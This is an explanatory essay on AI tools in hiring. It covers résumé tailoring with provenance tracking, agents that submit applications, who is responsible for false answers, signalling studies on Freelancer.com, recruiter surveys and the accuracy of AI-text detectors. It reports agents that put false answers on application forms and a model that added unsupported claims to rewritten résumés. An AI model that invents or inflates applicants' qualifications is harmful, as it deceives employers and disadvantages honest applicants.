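Some systems try to prevent made-up claims by requiring a source for each line. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes one that stores a person's old résumés and career records and searches them for experience relevant to a job advertisement. Only text from those records can appear under a named employer. If the system finds too little, it may generate suggestions for the user, but it keeps them out of the finished résumé.

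Abhinav tested the system on nine job advertisements, using about fifteen years of one candidate's records. The system's own measure of fit improved most for a senior data analyst job, rising from 59 to 82. The candidate's current résumé emphasised AI work, but the search found older experience with business data that the job called for. For two scientific programming jobs outside the candidate's experience, the score fell by eight points because the search found material that only looked relevant.

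The data analyst result is encouraging, because the résumé became more persuasive by adding facts the candidate had left out. But Abhinav didn't measure how accurately the system traced each line to its source, and a source doesn't prove a claim is true, since an old résumé may already contain an exaggeration. The system can also save text it has generated and reuse it, so a false line that gets through review once could later be mistaken for evidence.

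### Agents that fill in and submit applications

Some products submit job applications as well as drafting them. LoopCV's *AI Job Application Agent* searches more than 30 job boards, tailors the user's CV, writes a cover letter, answers screening questions and submits the application automatically. The user can review and edit the answers, which are based on their CV, profile and previous answers. LoopCV's competitor Jobscan requires the user to review every application before it is submitted.

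Agents that apply for jobs on a user's behalf have been around for several years. In 404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’*, a reporter used one to apply for 17 jobs in an hour. The bot wrote a résumé and a cover letter, and told one company that the reporter was authorised to work. Marketplace's *For some job seekers, AI-powered “resume spammers” are a good fit* (2024) interviewed Aki Ito, a journalist who had tried several of these services. She had first thought the idea was crazy, but said she would consider using one in future.

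A wrong answer is more serious when an agent applies for jobs quickly. If the agent saves a false "Yes" to "Do you have five years' experience?" and reuses it at the reporter's pace, it will send that answer to 17 employers within an hour.

Agents may soon talk to each other as well. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) simulated screening in which a candidate's agent and an employer's agent exchanged evidence before deciding who should advance. With GPT-5.5, the exchange raised the share of advancing applications from 33.3 to 39.3 percent. An employer's agent could ask what a vague line in an application means, but the candidate's agent would answer immediately, perhaps before the candidate had seen the question.

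#### Whose statement it is

Suppose an applicant has three years' experience and her AI agent ticks the box for five. The simplest view is that the statement is hers, because the form is in her name, she set the agent to work, and she will get the interview. People can lie through a cash machine, so they can presumably lie through an agent too. This view also lets the employer hold her responsible for the answer. If applicants could disown what their agents ticked, employers could not rely on application forms.

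The applicant may never have seen the question. If so, she didn't know there was an answer to have a belief about, and she is at most negligent. Treating the false answer as hers alone would then mean that nobody lied, even though the employer was told something plainly false.

Others would treat a box the agent ticks as the agent's own assertion, because the agent chooses the answer and delivers it. Similarly, lawyers are responsible for a false figure they give the other side. But an agent might not hold beliefs in the way the usual definition of lying requires, and an applicant could argue that ticking a box for her is no different from typing a sentence for her.

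The company that sells the agent is also partly responsible, because it decides whether the agent asks, leaves the box empty or guesses when the user's records contain no answer. If the company lets the agent guess, it knows that some of the guesses will be false, even if it doesn't know which ones.

These views conflict less if we separate whose word the employer may rely on from who is to blame when it is false. The employer should be able to treat the answer as the applicant's, however it got onto the form. The blame depends on how the error arose. If she told the agent to claim five years of experience, most of the blame is hers, though an agent that had the correct figure helped her deceive the employer. If the agent counted two part-time jobs from the same three years as six years of experience, she could have caught the mistake only by checking. If it guessed to finish the form, most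 of the blame lies with the company that let it guess.

This gives companies a reason to make users review applications, but review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes EZCollegeApp, a system that shows a source for each suggestion and leaves submission to the student, partly because of the risk of misrepresentation. This is a good design, but Takano, working with a list of true facts and a fixed checking procedure, removed only about 55 percent of the claims Claude had invented. A tired applicant on her twentieth form has no such list, although she does know her own career. She will check more reliably if the agent marks the few answers it isn't sure of than if it asks her to approve forty completed boxes at once.

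### A good exchange, step by step

A care assistant has worked nights at a nursing home for four years and wants a job as a senior carer. The employer asks for two years' experience supervising staff and for medicines training, with the date of the training. She pastes the job advertisement and her notes into an AI assistant and asks it to make her look like a supervisor. Her notes contain little except that new staff always come to her with questions.

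If the assistant starts writing at once, it will have to fill the gaps, and it can see from the advertisement exactly what the employer would like to read. So it first asks, "Have you ever been in charge of a shift? And have you done any medicines training, and if so, when?"

She answers that she ran the shift on about 30 nights last winter, with two other care assistants, because the senior carer was off sick. She hadn't mentioned it because it wasn't her official job. She has done the home's own medicines course but can't remember when. The assistant then offers her this:

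> Ran night shifts with two other care assistants on about 30 nights last winter, covering for the senior carer. New night staff regularly come to me with questions.
>
> In-house medicines training, completed [month and year, to be confirmed with your employer].

"Ran night shifts" is a stronger claim than anything in her notes, and it is true. The number of nights and the reason for them let the employer judge how much supervising she has done. The assistant leaves the date blank and asks for it in brackets, which are hard to miss, because a made-up month would look as convincing as a real one and she might not notice it.

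The application form has a list of options for years of supervisory experience. The applicant tells the assistant to choose two years, saying that everybody rounds up. It replies: "I won't put two years, because you've told me you supervised for about 30 nights. 'Less than one year' is accurate, and you can describe those nights in the box for further information."

The assistant gives its reason in one sentence and offers her something she can use. It also tells her that it did not put two years on the form, so she won't send it believing otherwise. If the assistant were submitting the form itself and she still insisted, it should stop and leave that answer to her.

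#### The objection that this is paternalistic

The care assistant could object that she is an adult, that she knows nursing homes far better than a language model does, and that a pen would have let her write what she wanted. Perhaps managers there treat "two years" as a preference and would interview someone who has worked 30 shifts without trouble. If software rejects everyone who ticks "less than one year", she may lose a job she could do well because the AI wouldn't overstate her experience, while an applicant with a less careful tool gets the interview.

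The assistant declines because the false claim could harm other people, namely the manager, who may leave the person hired in charge of residents at night, and the applicants who answered the same question truthfully. It is therefore not acting for her own good, as in the usual complaint against paternalism, nor does it override her choice, since she can still tick "two years" herself. By asking about her shifts, it also found the best evidence in her application, which she had planned to leave out.

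The objection is stronger against an assistant that interferes when nobody else would be deceived. If she wants to mention a career break and the assistant leaves it out because employers might dislike it, the assistant is putting its own view of her interests ahead of hers. It should also defer to her about words she understands better. If her nursing home calls running a shift "supervising", she can use that word, as long as the line still includes how many nights she did it.

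The screening software may keep her from getting an interview because she told the truth on a form with no room for her real experience. An honest assistant can't prevent that, but it can help her write a short message to the manager about the 30 nights, so that someone at the nursing home may hear about them even if the software rejects her form.

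## Cover letters on Freelancer.com: accurate text that tells employers less

An assistant that never writes a false claim can still leave employers knowing less about applicants. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers hire people from around the world for short jobs such as fixing a website. Applicants name a price and send a short cover letter. The economist Anaïs Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

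In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans the AI Bid Writer, which reads a job advertisement and the worker's profile and writes a cover letter with one click. Employers could not see which workers had used it.

### Why a tailored letter meant something

Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973, explains how a letter can be informative even if nothing in it proves anything. Suppose a letter written for one particular job raises a programmer's expected earnings by $3. A programmer who sees at once how to do the job can write the letter with effort worth $1 to her. Another, who would have to puzzle over the advertisement, would need effort worth $5 to him. Only the first programmer finds the letter worth writing, so an employer who receives one can guess that the writer is able. If a tool writes the letter without effort from either programmer,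 both send one and the employer can't tell them apart, even if both letters are entirely true.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this pattern in 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each letter from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general merits such as clear English and relevant experience. Points on the five job-specific criteria counted double, and a letter lost all of them if it was more than 96 percent identical to another by the same worker.

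Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average letter scored 5.2. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, raising the score by one standard deviation, or about 3 points, improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the advertisement and applying, but the same worker scored higher on letters that took longer.

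Among people who got the job, each extra point in the letter's score also went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the work with a five-star rating. That link shrank by about two fifths when Galdin and Silbert controlled for time spent applying and other differences between workers, which suggests that employers valued tailored letters largely as evidence of effort.

### What changed after the AI Bid Writer

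Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. In one high-scoring AI-written letter, the worker repeats the employer's request for a horizontally scrolling website section and promises that the proposed method "works on the demo site", but nothing in the letter shows whether anyone had tried it. Neither research team checked whether the letters were true, but signalling theory predicts the same loss of information even if they were true.

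Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on letters with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in a group that gets something with the change in a group that doesn't. If tailoring rose by three points among workers with the tool and by one point among workers without it, the estimated effect would be two points. Workers with access applied for far more jobs than those without, but the two groups' letters had been about equally tailored before the tool came out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the AI Bid Writer came out, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that any difference GPT-4 made between the two groups had stopped changing within a month.

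Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, even though workers with access still wrote many letters without it. Access raised the share of letters written with the tool by only about 12 percentage points in this comparison, so the effect of using it was about eight times as large, at 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent the most generic letters improved the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5 percent, but this result did not hold in checks that allowed for other differences between the groups.

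Meanwhile, employers began to give tailoring less weight. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent overall, by 70 percent for letters written with the AI Bid Writer, and by 36 percent for letters written without it. Workers who still read the advertisement and wrote their own letters therefore seem to have received less credit for doing so. But ChatGPT may have written some of the letters written without the AI Bid Writer, so 36 percent may overstate the loss to people who wrote unaided.

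The fall was 51 percent among employers who had hired on the site before and 29 percent among those who hadn't. Many employers turned to workers' histories instead. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 percent. This was a sensible response, but it favours established workers over newcomers. Across the site, the shares of jobs that led to interviews, hires and finished work stayed about the same, and so did pay.

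The 52 percent figure compares the market before and after April 2023 without a control group, so it can't separate the effect of the AI Bid Writer from that of ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert found that tailoring began to matter less soon after ChatGPT's release, and mattered even less after the site introduced its own tool. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03 percent of the variation in who got a callback, although with about 50 applicants for each job, no single feature would explain much.

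By the spring and summer of 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only as much as a $15 price cut. Letters from the site's tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, and workers who spent longer on them scored lower. Among hired workers, the scores no longer predicted who would finish the job well. Scores varied more than before ChatGPT, but employers could learn less from the differences.

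### A market in which letters cost nothing

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers. Language models may also have changed which jobs employers post and how well people do them. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT and then made the letters in it worthless. In the model, each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort to make this sum as large as possible:

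chance of getting the job × (price − cost of doing the job) − cost of effort

A worker's cost of effort is effort² ÷ (2 × exp(ability)), so one extra unit of ability lowers the cost of the same effort by about 63 percent. More effort produces a better letter on average, and the employer uses the letter to guess the worker's ability.

Galdin and Silbert can't observe ability, so they infer it from workers' behavior. Suppose two workers would gain equally from a little more effort, but one stops after a minute and the other after four. The second must find effort easier, so Galdin and Silbert treat that worker as more able in their model.

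They then imagined that anyone could write a perfect letter for nothing. Employers would learn nothing from letters and would have to choose by price and by what else they could see, such as a worker's reputation and country. The model predicts these changes from the market before ChatGPT:

| Group | Change when letters cost nothing |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth of workers | Employers hire them 19% less often |
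| Least able fifth of workers | Employers hire them 14% more often |
| Workers as a whole | 4% worse off |
| Employers | Less than 1% better off |
| Workers and employers together | 1% worse off |

Able workers lose out partly because the job tends to cost them more to do, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. Without a letter to justify a higher price, they lose work to cheaper rivals. Among the most able fifth, those with the highest costs get hired 24 percent less often. Employers end up with less able workers but pay about 5 percent less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. So in the model, applicants are the ones harmed when employers lose information.

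The result rests on the assumption that able workers find tailored letters easier to write. If long letters came mostly from people with time to spare, the model's estimates of ability would reflect free time instead. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports Galdin and Silbert's assumption, though only for workers who were hired. The size of the loss also depends on able workers having higher costs. If they had lower costs, competition on price would favour them anyway, and losing the information in the letters would matter much less.

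The model also leaves out ways people might adapt. In it, employers can't test applicants, and AI doesn't make anyone better at the job. Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. And real letters had not lost all their value by 2024. The 19 percent is therefore more useful as an estimate of how much able workers had relied on their letters than as a forecast.

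### When writing help informs employers

An earlier experiment gives a much more favourable picture of writing help. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who signed up to an online job market in June and July 2021. A random half got a program that underlined mistakes in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections. In the main comparison, which covers the 194,700 people who wrote a profile and passed the site's checks, 3.3 percent of those with the program found work within a month, compared with 3.1 percent of those without it, an increase of 8 percent.

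Employers privately rated the people they had hired, and the average was 8.84 out of 10 in both groups. If employers had been treating good writing as a signal of ability, van Inwegen and colleagues argue, the program should have fooled them and the ratings should have dropped. In a revised version of the paper, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) add that employers were just as likely to rehire workers who had used the program. (Van Inwegen now publishes as Wiles.)

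The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, since only about one in fourteen hires in the group with the program happened because of it. If employers had rated those extra workers a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, about the standard error of the comparison. A calculation by van Inwegen and colleagues makes it unlikely that the extra workers scored 2.3 points lower, but the experiment could have missed mild disappointment among employers.

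Van Inwegen and colleagues explain their result with a model. Unlike Spence's, it assumes that the effort of writing a good résumé varies between people but doesn't depend on their ability. A good résumé shows employers how able a worker is, so only able workers gain from writing one. Some able workers write so badly that employers can't distinguish them from the less able. When writing gets easier, more of these workers can show their ability. The less able then lose out, because employers expect less of anyone whose résumé is still unclear.

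Both results can be true because the tools do different things. The 2021 program could only correct what people had written, so it couldn't add an understanding of the job that they lacked. Suppose a programmer who wants the horizontal scrolling job types, "did this before, only css, no plugin, 2 hour", and an assistant turns her note into good English. The employer now knows that she has a method and how long it should take. If another programmer clicks a button and gets a fluent paragraph about horizontal scrolling, the employer learns almost nothing about him, and the paragraph could hide that he can't do the job.

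The scale of use also differed. Only half of the newcomers on one site got the correction program, so employers had little reason to start distrusting tidy profiles. Van Inwegen and colleagues themselves expected writing technology to "ruin" writing as a signal.

#### Writers working in a second language

People who write in a second language have the strongest claim to this kind of help, since poor English can hide unrelated skills. More than 80 percent of the workers in the experiment came from countries where English isn't the native language, and the program improved their spelling more than other workers'. But it did not close the gap in hiring. Without the program, 2.6 percent of workers from non-English-speaking countries found work, compared with 5.1 percent of workers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The program raised both shares by a similar proportion, although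 the estimates for each group are imprecise.

A tool that writes whole letters could help them more at first, because it can also save them hours of finding the right words. Whether that advantage lasts depends on what employers look at once they stop trusting letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, at the same price and signalled ability, employers valued South Asian workers about $75 less on average than workers from European countries where most people don't speak English as a first language. A convincing letter may have been one of the few ways for a South Asian newcomer to overcome that preference. But the model predicts only small changes in hiring between countries when letters become worthless.

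### Whether anyone is at fault

A web developer in Karachi might read the advertisement, know how to do the job and ask an assistant to put her plan into better English. Every sentence in her letter would be true. Writing it unaided wouldn't restore employers' trust in letters, and she would probably lose the job to someone with better English. Employers also have no obvious right to use cover letters as a test, since letters measure fluency and free time along with ability. The test was wasteful too, because dozens of people had to write letters for a job only one of them could get. When it stopped working, employers found other information to go by.

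The opposing argument is that people can do harm together even when no one person's share is noticeable. If a thousand herders each add a cow to a shared pasture, no single cow ruins it, but together the cows eat all the grass. Able workers who wrote their own letters lost part of their reward without agreeing to it. The developer may also lose overall, because she gains from using the tool herself but loses when everyone else uses it.

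The developer has the stronger argument, because she gives the employer accurate information that her English might otherwise have hidden. Her defence is much weaker for someone who never reads the advertisement. Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI Bid Writer's letters within a minute of clicking the button. Some had no doubt read the advertisement first, but anyone who hadn't and still sent a letter with the words "I understand that you need" was telling the employer something false.

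Cui and colleagues' data include more than 600,000 letters that workers produced with the AI Bid Writer. A company that decides how an assistant should respond to such requests decides for all of them at once, so it can't excuse itself by saying that one letter makes no difference. Anthropic asks Claude to think in a similar way, by imagining 1,000 users sending the same message. Freelancer.com had a further responsibility, because employers were also its customers and it didn't show them which letters came from its tool.

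An assistant could ask how the user would do the job and what similar work she has done, then write the cover letter from her answers. An able worker can answer in a minute, but someone who hasn't understood the job would need longer, so employers could again learn something about the sender from the letter. This would be better than refusing to write cover letters, which would hurt the developer in Karachi and lead most other users to switch to another assistant.

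The evidence that this would help is indirect. Cui and colleagues compared AI-drafted letters by the same worker and found that about three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer. The average chance was 0.44 percent. Workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing may not be the cause. A worker who wants to bluff could also get the answers from a different assistant, but people who send a letter within a minute of clicking a button may not bother.

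## How employers detect and respond to AI-written applications

On Freelancer.com, employers gave cover letters less weight after AI made tailored letters easy to produce. Many recruiters elsewhere try to identify AI-written applications, and some reject them. Recruiters object both to machine-written text and to untrue claims, but surveys often mix the two complaints.

### What recruiters object to

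Most of the figures come from companies that sell hiring software or résumé tools and have a commercial interest in attitudes toward AI applications. The *2026 Hiring Trends Report* from Resume Genius, which sells résumé software, is based on a survey of 1,500 American hiring managers in June 2026. Forty-nine percent called "heavily AI-generated" application materials a red flag, second only to frequent job changes at 65 percent. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI-Written Applications Are Now the #2 Red Flag in Hiring*, points to a double standard, since 58 percent of the managers themselves use AI to screen résumés.

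A red flag doesn't always lead to rejection. In the company's 2024 survey, 20 percent of managers said suspected AI content would definitely stop them from hiring someone. The word "heavily" is vague, since one manager may have had an unedited ChatGPT letter in mind and another a good résumé with a few familiar phrases.

Some objections to AI-written applications are about sameness. Daniel Chait, the chief executive of the hiring software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that recruiters often get hundreds or thousands of applications within a day or two and that "they all start to look the same". The software developer Tom MacWright, quoted in Willison (2026), describes applications that link to an AI-generated portfolio, which links to AI-generated code. He complains that he knows nothing about these applicants except which tools they use, though he doesn't accuse them of inventing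 jobs.

Manning reports in HRO Today on another Resume Genius survey, of 1,000 American hiring managers. Seventy-seven percent said that many résumés appear to be AI-generated, but 76 percent said that résumés had improved overall and 78 percent said that they were better tailored to the job.

Employers also complain about false content. In *AIResumeBuilder.com Survey*, 61 percent of 929 hiring managers said AI résumés frequently make candidates look more qualified than they are, and 49 percent said candidates often struggle to back up AI-enhanced claims in interviews. In Greenhouse's latest survey, 55 percent of the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have, according to *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026). Applicants made such claims long before ChatGPT, so the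 figure can't show how much of the problem AI has caused.

The most widely reported result comes from a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 90 percent believed they had turned away real candidates because an application seemed fake or AI-generated, and 34 percent said they often did so. The phrase "fake or AI-generated" covers both invented applicants and real ones who used a chatbot. The headline of Cawley's *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (2026) says that 90 percent of recruiters "admit" to such rejections, but recruiters can only guess whether an applicant they never spoke to was genuine.

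Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) says that 91 percent of American recruiters have spotted candidate deception. From Day One's report on a webinar with a Greenhouse vice president gives the same percentage for recruiters and hiring managers who have "spotted or suspected" deception, which can range from an overstated skill to a deepfake. The 91 percent could therefore include recruiters who only suspected a candidate of overstating a skill.

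Some recruiters distinguish between using AI and being dishonest. Gentle (2026), in *AI-Generated CVs Are Slowing UK Hiring*, argues that using AI to improve grammar or structure is very different from using it to invent qualifications, and that employers shouldn't try to identify every CV written with AI's help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes a survey by the résumé-writing company TopResume in which 52 percent of hiring managers accepted AI for proofreading or help with drafting, while one in five would reject a résumé created with AI.

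### One job posting at The Markup

The news site The Markup advertised for an engineer and got more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Andrew Losowsky, an editor there, had to read them all. Losowsky (2026) explains in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* that the site had not banned AI help with applications. His objections went well beyond help with phrasing.

Many answers to "Why do you want to work with us?" followed the same four-sentence pattern and summarised The Markup's About page and job advertisement. A few included the words "ChatGPT says". Losowsky learned little about the applicants from these answers, but they weren't necessarily false.

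Losowsky found other problems by comparing facts. Several applicants shared a phone number or email address, and some listed different employers on LinkedIn and on their résumés. One man said he had often worked with journalists on data dashboards at a trucking company, which fit The Markup's job ad much better than it fit trucking. Another claimed to have built The Markup's website and its privacy tool, Blacklight, which Losowsky knew was untrue.

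Losowsky followed up with some of the suspicious applicants. One listed a job at a company where Losowsky knew someone, who confirmed the job and recommended him highly. In the video interview, the man said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it was freezing there that day, although the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. Losowsky later showed a screenshot to his contact, who said this was not the person the company had hired. The work history was real but belonged to someone else, so even a perfect AI detector would have missed the deception.

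Losowsky removed the advertisement from three large job sites after less than a day and looked for applicants through The Markup's own contacts. Few suspicious applications arrived after that, and he put together a strong shortlist and hired an engineer. But other employers who do the same will hear less often from good applicants who know nobody in the field.

### Whether people can recognise AI writing

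Most employers in two surveys believed they could detect AI-written applications, but neither survey tested whether they were right. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report*, 80 percent of hiring managers said they could spot an AI-written résumé at a glance. BCG's *UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications* found that 66 percent of 250 British business leaders thought it was easy to detect AI in applications.

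*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions written for job, dating and lodging sites and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance.

Readers tended to attribute a text to a human if it used "I", contractions or details about family, but none of these was a reliable sign. Because the mistakes were predictable, Jakesch and colleagues could pick out AI-written descriptions that readers took for human more often than descriptions people had actually written.

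Those results come from language models older than ChatGPT and from readers with no special experience. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people classify 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. Readers who often used AI for their own writing did very well without any training, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one article.

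A recruiter who uses ChatGPT every day may be much better at spotting AI-written text than the people Jakesch and colleagues tested. But the expert readers judged whole articles, and five of them voted. A recruiter usually works alone and quickly, and résumés are made of short, formulaic lines that people also copy from templates. Some of the 80 percent who say they can tell at a glance are probably right, but many have probably never found out how often they are wrong.

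Some employers look for human error instead. BCG found that 69 percent of the business leaders preferred applications with minor mistakes. This is a poor test because anyone can ask an assistant to add a typo, and careful writers who make no mistakes look suspicious. Cawley reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (2026) that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI.

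### How detection software scores a text

The simplest AI detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and mostly choosing likely ones. The detector therefore uses a language model to calculate how likely each word in an application was, given the words before it.

To calculate a measure called perplexity for a four-word phrase, the detector multiplies the probabilities of the words, takes the fourth root to get a typical probability per word, and divides 1 by the result. If the words in "proven track record of" have invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the phrase has a perplexity of about 2.8. If those in "to an angry person", from Jan Dekker's letter, have invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, its perplexity is about 18. A low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but a person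 who writes "proven track record of" gets the same low score.

Newer detectors learn to tell human writing from AI writing by training on examples. In a 2024 technical report on the detector Pangram, its developers Emi and Spero describe training a classifier on human texts paired with AI texts on the same subject. They then found human texts that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and trained it further on those and on new AI counterparts to them. The classifier can use many features of word choice and structure at once, so it doesn't have to flag every predictable sentence as AI-written.

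Every detector gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it flags the text. A lower cut-off catches more AI writing but also flags more text written without AI. The share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. They tested them on résumés, news articles, reviews and other kinds of text, along with AI versions from several models. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. One of them, Pangram, almost never labeled human writing as AI or AI writing as human. It did well even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text from "humanizers", programs that reword AI writing to disguise it. It was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5 percent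 without missing much more of the AI text.

Contrary to common belief, software can now detect AI writing, at least when the best detector is used on text that comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model. But many applications mix the two. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi tested detectors on human writing that AI had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged text with only minimal changes and struggled to tell light polishing from heavy rewriting. An applicant who had an assistant fix her commas could therefore get the same flag as one who had it write the whole letter, although many employers accept the first and not the second.

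#### Writers working in a second language

Early detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders. People with a smaller vocabulary choose common words more often, which makes their writing more predictable, and the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the essays, the false positive rate dropped to about 12 percent.

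Detectors that learn from many features should be less biased against non-native writers. Emi and Spero found no such bias in Pangram, but they were testing their own product. Employers can't assume the same of every detector, so they should ask the vendor for the detector's false positive rate on applications from non-native writers.

### How many unaided writers get flagged

The average job advertisement on Greenhouse's platform attracts about 254 applicants, according to Fortune, so four advertisements bring in roughly 1,000 applications. Suppose applicants wrote half of these with AI, and the employer's detector flags 90 percent of the AI-written applications and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 450 applications correctly and 25 wrongly, so about one in 19 flagged applicants wrote without AI.

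The proportion of AI flags that are wrong depends heavily on how many applicants use AI. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* reports that 78 percent of candidates in Britain, Ireland and Germany use AI to tailor their CVs or applications, although tailoring includes light editing. An employer that bans AI might get far fewer AI-written applications.

| Written with AI, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags at a 5% false positive rate | Share of these flags that are wrong | Wrong flags at a 0.5% false positive rate |
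|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% | 4 or 5 |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% | 2 or 3 |
| 780 | 702 | 11 | 1.5% | 1 |

If most applicants obey the ban, a third of the people this employer accuses of breaking it will be innocent. If most applicants use AI, very few flags are wrong, but each person who wrote their own application still has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged. Someone who applies for 50 jobs without using AI would expect two or three wrong flags.

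The average also doesn't show who is wrongly flagged. Suppose that 100 of the 500 people who wrote without AI were writing in a second language, and that the detector flags 61 percent of them, as early detectors did, but only 5 percent of the rest. It would wrongly flag 61 second-language writers and 20 others. Second-language writers would make up a fifth of the people who wrote without AI but receive about three quarters of the wrong flags.

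A recruiter who relies on instinct may do much worse. If she judges 52 percent of AI-written applications and 52 percent of human-written ones correctly, she will wrongly suspect 240 of the 500 people who wrote without AI.

### Why a correct flag does not show that a claim is false

A detector analyses wording and has no access to the applicant's employment record, so it gives "Led a team of three" much the same score whether or not she led anyone. It may flag a web developer who used an assistant to describe a real project and miss someone who made up a degree in her own words. Jon Andrewes, the hospice director, invented his degrees nearly two decades before ChatGPT came out.

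There is some evidence that AI-written applications are more likely to contain false claims. In Takano's tests, Claude added unsupported claims to almost every résumé it rewrote under ordinary instructions. But if nearly all AI-written résumés contain some exaggeration and 78 percent of applicants use AI, flagging an application as AI-written does little to help employers tell serious liars from everyone else, and it doesn't show which line is wrong. A flag is a reason to check the claims that matter for the job, but employers should check those for every applicant.

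Checking takes time, and employers do it in different ways. In Greenhouse's latest survey, which covered five countries, 57 percent of recruiters had added another human interview, according to Human Resources Director, and 52 percent of employers already used AI interviews. Greenhouse, which sells software for AI interviews, argues that people can't interview enough applicants because only three in 100 applications lead to an interview. Among British and Irish employers using AI interviews, 36 percent told Greenhouse that they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed, Kitson reports. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in publishing that figure, and employers can't easily know whom they would have missed.

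Interviews can also mislead employers, because some applicants read from AI-generated scripts. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 32 percent of American hiring managers said they had caught applicants doing this. A script helps less when the interviewer asks about details of past work. A shop assistant could say at once what customers complained about most often and how she answered them, while someone who had never done the work would have to invent an answer that fits the rest of the application.

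### What employers allow

Anthropic has tried both banning and allowing AI in job applications. A February 2025 Fortune headline quoted its message to candidates as "Please do not use AI." The company wanted candidates' own words so it could understand why they were interested in working there and judge how well they communicated. The request was reasonable because an employer that wants to learn how someone writes has to see something that person wrote. Many people still found it odd from a company that sells a writing assistant.

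Under new guidance Anthropic published in July 2025, candidates should write the first draft of an application themselves and may then use Claude to refine it. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home tests unless Anthropic allows it. The new rule lets a second-language writer fix her English but requires her to decide what to say. It is even harder to enforce than the ban, because a detector can't show who wrote the first draft. But an assistant given the rule can follow it by asking the applicant for a rough draft first.

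In its job advertisements, the British Civil Service describes AI as a useful tool for supporting an application but requires every example to be truthful, accurate and from the applicant's own experience. It may withdraw an application that presents other people's experiences, or ones generated by AI, as the applicant's own. The Markup had no rule against AI help, but Losowsky still treated false work histories as a reason to doubt an applicant.

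Amazon has concentrated on interviews. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that the company's guidelines for recruiters said candidates could be disqualified for using AI tools in an interview without permission. An interviewer who asks a programmer to solve a problem wants to see how the programmer thinks, so secretly using AI defeats the purpose even if the answer is correct.

The Civil Service has the best rule for most jobs. It forbids what harms employers and other applicants, and the Civil Service can enforce it by asking applicants about an example they gave, without having to prove who chose the words. A ban on AI that nobody can enforce mainly hurts the applicants who obey it. A ban makes sense when writing is part of the job, but then the employer would learn more from a short supervised writing exercise than from a letter written at home.

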